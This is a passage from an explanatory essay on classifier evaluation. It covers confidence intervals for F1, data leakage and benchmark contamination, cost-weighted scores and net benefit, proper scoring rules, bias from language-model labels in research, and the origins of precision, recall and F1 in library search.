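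The sample size for recall is the number of harmful messages in the test set, so a set of 10,000 messages can still give an imprecise estimate if few of them are harmful. The recall of 0.222 in the Bluesky audit came from only 27 unsafe posts, and its confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.41. For precision, the sample size is the number of flagged cases.

An evaluator can get an interval for F1 by applying Wilson's formula to the Jaccard coefficient, J, and converting each end with F1 = 2J/(1 + J). The formula applies to J because J is a proportion, but it does not apply directly to F1, which isn't a proportion of any fixed group. For filter A, J is 800 of 1,200, and the interval for F1 is again 0.78 to 0.82. With the same error rates on only 500 messages, J is 40 of 60, and the interval for F1 is 0.70 to 0.87.

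The bootstrap is a more general method. A computer draws 10,000 messages at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates F1 on the new set, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for macro F1, and for the difference between two filters if the computer scores both on every redrawn set. When messages come in groups, such as 40 from one angry user, the computer should draw users at random and include all their messages, because 40 similar messages give much less information than 40 independent ones. Neither method works well with very few positives.

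Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks. Only 16% of them, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

An interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. The perfect classifier with an F1 of 0.93 would get a narrow interval around 0.93, and the interval would not contain the true value of 1.

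### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the system, or its tuning, before the test. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reran studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better.

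Preprocessing is the least obvious route for leakage. Developers often rescale their data before training, for example by subtracting the average of each feature. If they compute that average over all the data, the test cases contribute to it, although this barely matters with thousands of cases. Choosing features using all the data can matter much more. Suppose a developer has 100 messages and 5,000 features unrelated to harm, and keeps the 20 that best match the labels. Those features match by chance, but because the developer used the test messages to pick them, they match the test labels too. A filter trained on them then appears to work although it has learned nothing about harm.

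Methods for handling rare positives carry a similar risk. SMOTE, a popular one, adds artificial positive cases to the training data by blending similar real ones. A developer who runs it before splitting the data puts blends of test cases into the training set. The test set also ends up with far too many positives, which alone can greatly increase precision. A fraud detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 0.58 when 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent, but 0.999 on a test set that is half fraud.

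If copies of training examples appear in the test set, a classifier can score well by memorizing them. During a raid, people may paste the same insult hundreds of times, and a random split puts copies in both sets. Suppose 300 of filter A's 1,000 harmful test messages were copies of messages it had trained on, and it caught all of them. It would then have caught 500 of the other 700, so its recall on new messages would be 0.71 instead of 0.80. Several scans of one patient, or many posts by one author, cause a milder form of the same problem.

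Time order matters because a random split lets a system train on messages sent after the ones it is tested on. A filter trained on December's slang has an advantage on November's messages that it will not have in use. Some features also leak the label. For example, a later suspension of the sender's account predicts harm very well, but it is not known when the message arrives.

Developers can also leak information through their own choices. Suppose they build 20 versions of a filter, all with a true F1 of 0.80, and report the best score. With 500 test messages, 50 of them harmful, the best of the 20 will average about 0.88 if their errors are independent. With 10,000 messages it will average about 0.82. Trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the highest F1 is the same mistake, though neighbouring thresholds produce similar errors, so the gain from luck is smaller. Whole communities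 can do it by reusing one test set for years. Liao and colleagues listed this kind of overfitting among the faults that critics keep finding across machine learning, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

### A clean test that did not transfer

Hundreds of papers have studied a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Their F1 scores range from about 0.70 to above 0.98, according to *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026). Earlier critics attributed much of the spread to preprocessing leakage, thresholds chosen on test data, and train-test splits that don't follow time order. Two of these critics, Hayat and Magnier, deliberately leaked test information to a minimal neural network, and it reached a recall of 99.9%.

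Musayev's own procedure prevents leakage by the first two routes. He splits the data into five parts and holds each one out in turn as the test set. He divides the remaining transactions into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Rescaling and SMOTE use only the training portion. He tries 99 thresholds on the validation portion, keeps the one with the best F1, and applies it unchanged to the test part. Leakage by the third route can still occur because his splits are random, not in time order.

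With this procedure, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning lowered the average threshold to 0.42, close to half the best F1, which is the best threshold for calibrated scores under Lipton and colleagues' rule. F1 was then 0.859, so tuning did not improve it. SMOTE made the result worse. Someone who read only this experiment might conclude that a random forest needs no special treatment for rare positives.

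Musayev then ran the procedure, with three test parts instead of five, on 45 other classification tasks, for a total of 2,025 trained models. The table gives the average change in F1 from tuning the threshold:

| Type of model | Card fraud | 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.045 | +0.044 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Small neural network | +0.015 | +0.035 |
| Random forest | −0.002 | +0.101 |

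The random forest gained the most of the four, but its gain varied widely from run to run (standard deviation 0.134). SMOTE combined with tuning raised F1 by 0.076 on average. The benefit of tuning was largest, at 0.120, with 15 to 40 negatives per positive, and fell to 0.045 with more than 100. Musayev suggests that when positives are very rare, the validation data contain too few of them to choose a threshold reliably. That fits the fraud data, where each validation portion contained about 79 frauds and the chosen thresholds varied a lot, but he did not test the explanation directly.

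The lesson about single data sets also applies to the 45 tasks. Thirty are synthetic, and the other 15 come from only three sources (handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine). The tasks are good evidence that the fraud result does not generalise, but weaker evidence that random forests usually gain the most.

### Leakage through a language model's training

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, so a test can leak into their training data even when its designers split their own data perfectly. OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly when the project had added it. OpenAI then used another model to question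 GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each of the questioned models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks.

The two faults of that benchmark therefore interact, because a model that fixes a bug in its own way fails an unfair test, while one that remembers the project's own fix passes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. Loose tests, good guesses and memory could each explain some of those passes, but the score doesn't show how many each explains.

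The organisers of TheoPhysEval tried to prevent leakage by using only problems without a public solution. Raju wrote that contributors therefore had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leakage. They have since published all 50 problems, which makes the set weaker evidence about any model trained on later text.

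### Repairs and their limits

Rechecking labels corrects plain mistakes, as long as reviewers also check a random sample of the cases where the system and the label agree. For contested cases, evaluators can publish every annotator's answer along with the majority answer, so readers can see how many of a filter's errors are matters of opinion. A label that measures the wrong concept needs to be replaced. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the program's developer on a label that combined cost with measures of health, and the bias fell sharply.

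Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many positive cases. Measuring a recall of 0.80 to within 0.02 requires about 1,540 harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, someone would have to judge about 154,000 random ones to find that many. Fewer judgments are needed if people judge a larger share of the messages that the filter scores highly and a smaller share of the rest, then weight each judged message by the number it represents. But a single harmful message found in the low-scoring group can then change the estimated recall a lot.

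Developers can prevent most leakage by splitting the data before doing anything else, keeping each sender's messages on one side of the split, putting the latest messages in the test set, choosing every setting on validation data, and running the final test once. Readers usually have to trust that they did so. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish each question with each model's response and score, and demonstrates this with 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 questions. Outsiders could then look for questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass, which often have a wrong reference answer. But published questions can leak into the training data of later models. Keeping the test secret avoids this, but then only its owners can check it for mistakes.

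Contested labels cannot be repaired. Rechecking worked in TheoPhysEval because the physicists could redo their calculations, but no calculation settles whether a sarcastic message is harmful. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, and the filter's F1 then measures agreement with that judgement.

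## Costs of errors and conclusions drawn from classifier output

Even if everyone accepted the reference labels, F1 would not tell a chat service whether to use filter A or filter B. Both score 0.80 on the same 10,000 messages. Filter A misses 200 harmful messages and raises 200 false alarms, while filter B misses 50 and raises 425. The better choice depends on how much damage a miss does compared with a false alarm. If one false alarm costs one unit, the total costs are:

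| Cost of a miss | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 400 | 475 |
| 1.5 units | 500 | 500 |
| 9 units | 2,000 | 875 |

Filter A has a slightly lower total cost if a miss and a false alarm cost the same, but filter B has less than half the total cost of filter A if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The totals are equal when a miss costs 1.5 times as much, which is also the weight F1 gives a miss relative to a false alarm at a score of 0.80. F1 therefore ranks these filters correctly only for a service with that cost ratio.

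### Scores as sums of utilities

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, argue that every sound score must be a total of this kind. Each case a classifier handles ends up in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix, and each cell has consequences for whoever uses the classifier. The value of those consequences for a single case, in money, months of life or any other unit, is the cell's utility. Writing u for the utilities and N for the number of cases, the average utility per case is

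(u_TP × TP + u_FP × FP + u_FN × FN + u_TN × TN) / N.

The argument rests on decision theory, in which a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The counts from a relevant test set estimate how often each outcome will happen, so the average utility over the test set estimates the classifier's expected utility per case. The utilities must not depend on the counts, because one missed threat does the same damage whether the filter missed ten others or a thousand.

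Accuracy, recall and specificity fit the formula. Accuracy gives every correct answer a utility of 1 and every error a utility of 0, so it is the right score for someone who considers both kinds of error equally bad. F1, precision and the Matthews correlation do not fit, because the weight they give an error changes with the classifier's own counts. Dyrland and colleagues conclude that in every classification problem, these scores will rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly.

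They also reject balanced accuracy, because its weights change with the prevalence in the test set. This complaint is weaker, since the weights are the same for all classifiers on any one test set. Balanced accuracy therefore misleads only a service whose cost ratio differs from the ratio those weights imply, which is nine to one for the filters' messages.

The assumption of constant utilities can also fail. Nurses who get two hundred alerts in a shift may stop reading them, in which case a late false alarm does more harm than an early one.

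A factory in Dyrland and colleagues' paper shows how far the usual scores can be from the money. It makes equal numbers of long-lasting and short-lived electronic components. The short-lived ones provide more power and go into expensive devices, but they cause severe damage in a device that needs a long-lasting part. Two classifiers, called X and Y here, sort the components:

| Component and classification | Value per component | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
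|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting, classified as long-lasting | +15 | 27% | 43% |
| Long-lasting, classified as short-lived | −35 | 23% | 7% |
| Short-lived, classified as short-lived | +165 | 35% | 32% |
| Short-lived, classified as long-lasting | −335 | 15% | 18% |
| Average value per component | | +3.5 | −3.5 |

Y has higher accuracy (0.75 against 0.62) and higher F1 for long-lasting components (0.77 against 0.59), but it loses money. Per hundred components, it makes 16 fewer mild errors, which each cost 50 compared with the right answer, but 3 more severe errors, which each cost 500.

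Y would be the better choice if the severe error cost less than 16/3 (about 5.3) times as much as the mild one, so a manager who knows only which error is worse cannot choose between X and Y. Dyrland and colleagues make the same point with a second set of prices, under which mistakes about short-lived components still cost more, but Y earns 7.3 per component and X earns 4.7.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

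The obvious reply is that most people cannot supply the utilities. Nobody has a price for a threat that reaches a teenager.

Dyrland and colleagues answer that an uncertain user should list the plausible sets of utilities, weight each by its probability, and use the average. For someone who has no idea which error is worse, the average counts both errors equally, which is equivalent to using accuracy.

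Dyrland and colleagues also tested how much errors in guessed utilities matter. They simulated pairs of fairly good classifiers, drew "true" utilities at random on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted how often each score ranked a pair in the wrong order. Accuracy did best among the standard measures, with 8.7% of pairs wrong. Using utilities with random errors of standard deviation 0.1 ranked only 4% wrong, and guessed utilities continued to do better until the errors reached roughly 0.15 to 0.25. The percentages depend on distributions the researchers chose, since nobody has surveyed the utilities of real classification problems, but the simulation is still decent evidence that a rough guess about costs is better than no guess.

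Averaging over possible utilities helps a person who is unsure how bad an error is, but it does not settle a disagreement between people. A harassed user and a user whose joke the filter deletes may each know very well how much an error harms them. Averaging their utilities requires choosing how much weight to give each user.

Many disagreements do not affect the choice, though. Everyone who thinks a miss is worse than 1.5 false alarms should prefer filter B, whether they put the figure at 2 or 200. A service can calculate this break-even ratio from the two confusion matrices before asking anyone how bad each error is. Then it only needs to ask whether they would put the figure above or below that ratio.

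### Net benefit

Medical statisticians have a measure, net benefit, that gets the costs from the threshold. Suppose a surgeon recommends advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour whenever the probability of cancer is at least t. At a probability of exactly t, she must be indifferent. The expected benefit of operating on a cancer, t × benefit, then equals the expected harm of unnecessary surgery, (1 − t) × harm. It follows that

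harm / benefit = t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10% the ratio is 1/9, so the surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer she treats properly. Anyone who picks a threshold for acting on a probability has implicitly stated a ratio of costs. Net benefit uses that ratio to subtract false positives from true positives:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The result is in units of true positives per case. At a threshold of 10%, it is 0.078 for filter A and 0.090 for filter B. The gap of 0.0125 is equivalent to catching 125 more harmful messages or raising 1,125 fewer false alarms per 10,000 messages. The second figure equals the difference between the total costs of 2,000 and 875.

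Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. Its net benefit was therefore 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443.

Judging that figure requires comparing it with what doctors could do without a model. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to everybody has a net benefit of 0.428, because cancer was so common in this group. Compared with giving it to everybody, the model spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary advanced surgeries, sparing 296 women is worth about 33 cancers, so the model's net advantage is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among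 894 women. This advantage is real but small, and the F1 of 0.82 does not show that.

Clinicians from different countries chose thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 false positives per cancer treated, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot net benefit over the whole range in a decision curve. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default policy at every threshold in the range, so clinicians who disagreed about how many false positives to accept could still agree that the model was worth using.

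The costs of errors are also why Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical measure. A developer who maximises the sum of recall and specificity treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. The same objection applies to tuning for F1, which often puts the threshold at 0.3 or 0.4, whereas the surgeons wanted 0.1.

### Proper scoring rules

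Net benefit depends on the model's probabilities being right, at least near the threshold. To check this, an evaluator needs a proper scoring rule, under which no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. If a kind of message is harmful 30% of the time, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 both have an expected score of 0.25.

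The absolute difference is an improper scoring rule. When the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of only 0.30. A model trained to minimise absolute error would therefore learn to call these messages certainly harmless.

At most thresholds, accuracy can also favor a model with wrong probabilities over one with correct ones. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a service should flag every message with a probability above 0.1 of being positive. It should therefore flag messages whose true probability is 0.3, even though 70% of them are negative. A model that wrongly gave these messages a probability of 0.05 would leave them unflagged, and so would have a higher expected accuracy than one that gave the true 0.3.

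Van Calster and colleagues call a measure semi-proper if the true probabilities get the best expected score but wrong ones can get the same score. Net benefit is semi-proper because it depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls, and AUROC is semi-proper because it depends only on how the probabilities rank the cases. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

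### The STRATOS guidance

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures for medical prediction models. They asked whether each measure is at least semi-proper and whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it either describes only statistical performance or measures the value of decisions with the costs of errors properly included.

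| Type of measure | Number judged | Number with both characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (separating the two groups), such as AUROC | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration (whether the probabilities match observed frequencies) | 6 | 6 |
| Overall closeness of probabilities to outcomes, such as the Brier score | 9 | 7 |
| Classification at a threshold, such as accuracy, precision and F1 | 11 | 0 |
| Clinical utility, such as net benefit | 3 | 3 |

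Seventeen measures have both characteristics, fourteen have one, and F1 is the only one with neither. It is improper, and because it leaves out true negatives, it favours some errors over others even when no one has stated what the errors cost.

F1 ranks at the bottom because of the second characteristic, which is harder to apply than the first. Precision also leaves out true negatives, and accuracy treats all errors as equally costly, yet the guidance treats both as having a purely statistical focus. The result on properness is firmer, and it covers all eleven classification measures. None is proper at the thresholds doctors usually need, so an author who replaced F1 with the Matthews correlation or balanced accuracy would still have an improper measure.

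For example, in the ovarian data, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a simple formula fitted to the same data. The correction did not change the ranking of the women by predicted risk, and the threshold stayed at 10%.

| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
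| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The correction pushed more women above the threshold, which caught 13 more cancers but added 105 false positives. Counting one cancer caught as worth nine false positives, net benefit rose only slightly. F1 fell sharply because, at a score of about 0.8, it rises only when each additional true positive brings fewer than 1.5 additional false positives. A developer who chose between the two versions by F1 would have kept the one with the wrong probabilities.

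For models meant to support clinical decisions, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group. They also accept precision together with its counterpart for negative cases, or recall together with specificity, as descriptive measures. The guidance does not cover tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it is unclear what counts as a true negative.

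### A better score and a better outcome

Net benefit still relies on an assumption about how much good a true positive does, which only a study that follows people can check. Such studies are rare. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In one group, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's breast X-rays and helped them look for cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

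AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% without AI (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, 12% lower than the 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, as Gommers and colleagues had designed it to do.

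The two results are closer than they look, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. The reported rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 262 and 93 without it. AI-supported reading therefore found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

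If all of the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen much further. One group may have had more cancers by chance, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those leads to treatment without benefit but raises sensitivity by the same amount.

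Interval cancers are so rare that researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%. This is one practical reason why people rely on accuracy even when they care about outcomes.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, commented on the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He called the fall in interval cancers clinically relevant, a stronger claim than the confidence interval supports. He also noted that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness, and that it covered one AI system and one type of machine in one country. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, an outcome that needs no further follow-up.

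### Classifier labels as research data

Scientists also act on classifier output when they use the labels as data. A political scientist might have a language model mark each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos do. The labels are an intermediate step towards the conclusion about the parties, which is what readers will remember.

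Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often conclusions drawn from language model labels are wrong. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science data sets and had 18 language models do each task with several versions of the instructions, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels and the human labels gave different results on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

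Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, compared with about half for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. GPT-4o did best, and its figure is an average over two kinds of hypothesis. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

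The 31% partly reflects how Baumann and colleagues defined a wrong conclusion. They treated the test on human labels as the truth, but even with human labels, a different set of texts would sometimes change whether a result was significant. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the rate approached 70%, but they also occurred further from it, and even strong effects sometimes vanished or changed sign. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced the risk by only five percentage points.

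F1 was a poor predictor of which conclusions were wrong. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to predict these errors. It explained only 15.4% of the variation, and F1 accounted for 7.7% of that, or about 1% of the total. In one essay-labelling task, some models had an F1 of 93% and led to wrong conclusions half the time. This may be partly because the F1 was weighted, so a model could score well while handling the rarer label badly.

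That 1% understates how useful F1 is, because the regression's separate terms for each task and each model account for some of the differences in F1. Higher F1 usually went with fewer wrong conclusions, and when F1 was below 0.5, the risk was typically above 40%. So a low F1 is good evidence that the later analysis will be unreliable, but a high F1 is only weak evidence that it will be sound.

Being able to choose the model and prompt also makes cheating easy. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. When they allowed only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. They recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried. Of the 93 papers they reviewed on labelling with language models,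 85 recommended using the models this way, and more than half of those 85 did not address validating the model.

### How labelling errors bias a comparison

Filter A can have a good F1 and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a researcher uses its flags to test whether anonymous users send more harmful messages than users who give their names. Each group sent 5,000 of the 10,000 messages, and 500 messages in each group are harmful. The filter catches 450 of the anonymous users' harmful messages and 350 of the named users', perhaps because named users write more politely. It wrongly flags 100 harmless messages in each group.

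The confusion matrix for all 10,000 messages is the same as before, with an F1 of 0.80. But the filter flags 11% of the anonymous users' messages and 9% of the named users'. By a standard test, the difference is more than three standard errors, and the researcher confidently reports a false conclusion.

The difference between the groups' flagged shares equals the true difference plus the difference in the filter's average error. Likewise, in an ordinary linear regression that predicts the labels from any number of variables, a variable's estimated effect is its true effect plus its effect on the labelling errors. The estimate is unbiased only if the average error does not change with the variables in the regression. A larger sample would not remove the bias, and would make a false result more statistically significant.

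Errors that are equally frequent in both groups usually distort the comparison less. If the filter's recall is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.022 in each group, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.80 − 0.022, or 0.778. A real gap of 4 percentage points would appear as 3.1. The researcher might miss a real difference, but would not systematically find one where none exists.

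Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this with 10,000 patient records, in which a new antibiotic raises the risk of a side effect. The true effect in their regression is 1.0. Three imaginary annotators read the records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
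| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it is and the other made it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then had eight language models rescore the essays from a real trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Human raters' scores had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. All eight were positive and significant, so the finding that the programme works still held, but a school deciding whether it was worth the money would get very different answers depending on which scores it used. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a modest effect, and the model with the largest effect had a correlation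 of 0.65. In a second study, on Russian state television, using some models' output reversed the original conclusion about how the news assigns credit and blame.

### Corrections and what they cost

A researcher can remove the bias by having people label a random sample of the texts and using it to estimate the model's errors. One method that Baumann and colleagues tested, design-based supervised learning, builds a corrected label for every text:

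corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / π.

π is the probability that the researcher picked the text for human labelling. A text that nobody checked keeps the model's label. If π is 0.1, each checked text stands for ten, so the model's error on it counts ten times. On average, the added term cancels the model's errors in each group, however bad they are. A second method, confidence-driven inference, is more likely to pick texts that it predicts the model got wrong, and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

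In the example with anonymous and named users, suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 messages, 500 from each group. The true difference is zero.

| Labels used | Average estimate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A's labels for all messages | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Filter A's labels, corrected with 1,000 human labels | 0 | 1.3 |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 0 | 1.9 |
| Human labels for all 10,000 messages | 0 | 0.6 |

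The correction removes the false finding and makes better use of the human labels than analysing them alone, but it more than doubles the standard error. If there were a real difference of two points, the corrected analysis would detect it only about a third of the time, while labelling everything by hand would detect it about nine times in ten. The filter's labels reduce this loss of power only to the extent that they are accurate, so its recall and precision do matter here.

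Baumann and colleagues found the same tradeoff on real data. The corrections brought false findings down to the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. This low rate is weak evidence in favor of using so few labels, because a test with so little data rarely finds anything, true or false. Even random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was still about 20%.

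The choice of method again depends on which error would do more harm. Baumann and colleagues advise using only human labels when a false discovery would do the most damage, and they consider model labels, with a careful choice of model and correction, when missing an effect would be worse.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) tells researchers to decide in advance how closely the model must agree with human labels for the study's purpose. No overall level of agreement would have exposed the problem with the anonymous users. The guide's advice to draw the human-labelled sample from every subgroup that the study will compare is more useful here, because the researcher could then calculate recall for each subgroup.

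When labels form a scale, such as essay grades, a model that is often one grade off can have the same agreement score as one that is occasionally three grades off. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the larger errors as much more harmful to later analysis. This is reasonable as a general rule, but small errors can also badly bias a comparison between two groups, for example if a model marks one group's essays a single grade too low and the other group's correctly.

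These checks and corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the annotators also overlook polite threats from named users, the corrected estimate will have the annotators' bias in place of the filter's, and the standard error will not reflect it.

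## Why precision, recall and F1 are reported by convention

Researchers have known about most of these faults for years, yet they still routinely report precision, recall and F1 for classifiers. The habit began in document search, where the faults do much less harm. Precision and recall date from the 1950s, when librarians and engineers needed to test search methods, and the F-measure came from the same field. The F-measure spread in the 1990s, after the organisers of a research competition decided they needed to rank entrants.

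### Testing library searches

In the early 1950s, several groups proposed new ways of indexing the growing mass of scientific papers. Cleverdon (1991) recalls that Mortimer Taube, a government librarian, found only about 7,000 different words in some 40,000 subject headings from a major card catalogue. Taube proposed indexing documents by single words and combining the words at search time. Many librarians disliked the new methods, and neither side had much data.

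According to Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, Kent, Berry and colleagues (1955) were the first to propose measures for comparing information retrieval systems, in *Machine literature searching VIII*. The measures were recall and what is now called precision. Saracevic says that they called precision "relevance" and that the name later changed because it caused confusion. *1949–1959: The dawn of computers*, a chapter on the history of search, gives the original name as "pertinency".

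Cleverdon ran the most influential early tests of indexing systems at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. In the first test, several hundred people each wrote a question based on a particular document, and a search succeeded if it found that document. Three traditional ways of indexing and Taube's single words did about equally well. In the second, researchers who had written aeronautics papers supplied the questions behind their research and judged which references were relevant to those questions. Cleverdon and Keen (1966), in *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems*, reported that single words gave the best results and indexes based on concepts the worst.

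Their report also has tables of fallout and generality next to recall and precision. Fallout is the false positive rate, and generality measures how common relevant documents are, a form of prevalence. A reader could use these figures and Bayes' rule to estimate the precision of the same search in a collection where relevant documents were rarer.

The first Cranfield team also spent one to two hours on each failed search to find out what had gone wrong. They traced 60% of the failures to indexing and only 6% to the system itself. Other researchers adopted the ratios, but Saracevic knows of only two later retrieval tests that analysed failures in this way.

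Precision suits document search because almost everything in a large collection is irrelevant to any one question. Suppose 50 of a million documents are relevant and two search engines each find 40 of them. One returns 100 documents and the other returns 1,000. Their specificities are nearly the same, at 0.9999 and 0.9990, but their precisions are 0.40 and 0.04. The user of the second engine must read through 960 irrelevant documents instead of 60.

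### Van Rijsbergen's measure

A pair of numbers doesn't always show which of two systems is better, because one can have higher recall and the other higher precision. C. J. van Rijsbergen, a computer scientist, worked on this problem in the 1970s. In the evaluation chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen (1979) starts with the set of relevant documents and the set of retrieved ones. He counts the documents that are in exactly one of the two sets, and divides by the sum of the sets' sizes:

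E = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN).

E is 0 for a perfect search and 1 for one that finds nothing relevant. For filter A it is 400/2,000, or 0.20, which is one minus its F1. Powers points out that F1 reinvents an older measure of how much two sets overlap, named after Dice. He adds that the F-measure got its name by accident, because van Rijsbergen used the letter F for a different function.

Van Rijsbergen did not think that this simple argument justified the measure. A physicist can put two objects on a scale to see which is heavier, but no experiment shows whether one pair of precision and recall values is better than another. He therefore used the mathematical theory of measurement, as he had in an earlier paper, to derive a general measure from assumptions about what users want. The general F-measure that came out of this work has a weight, β:

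F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

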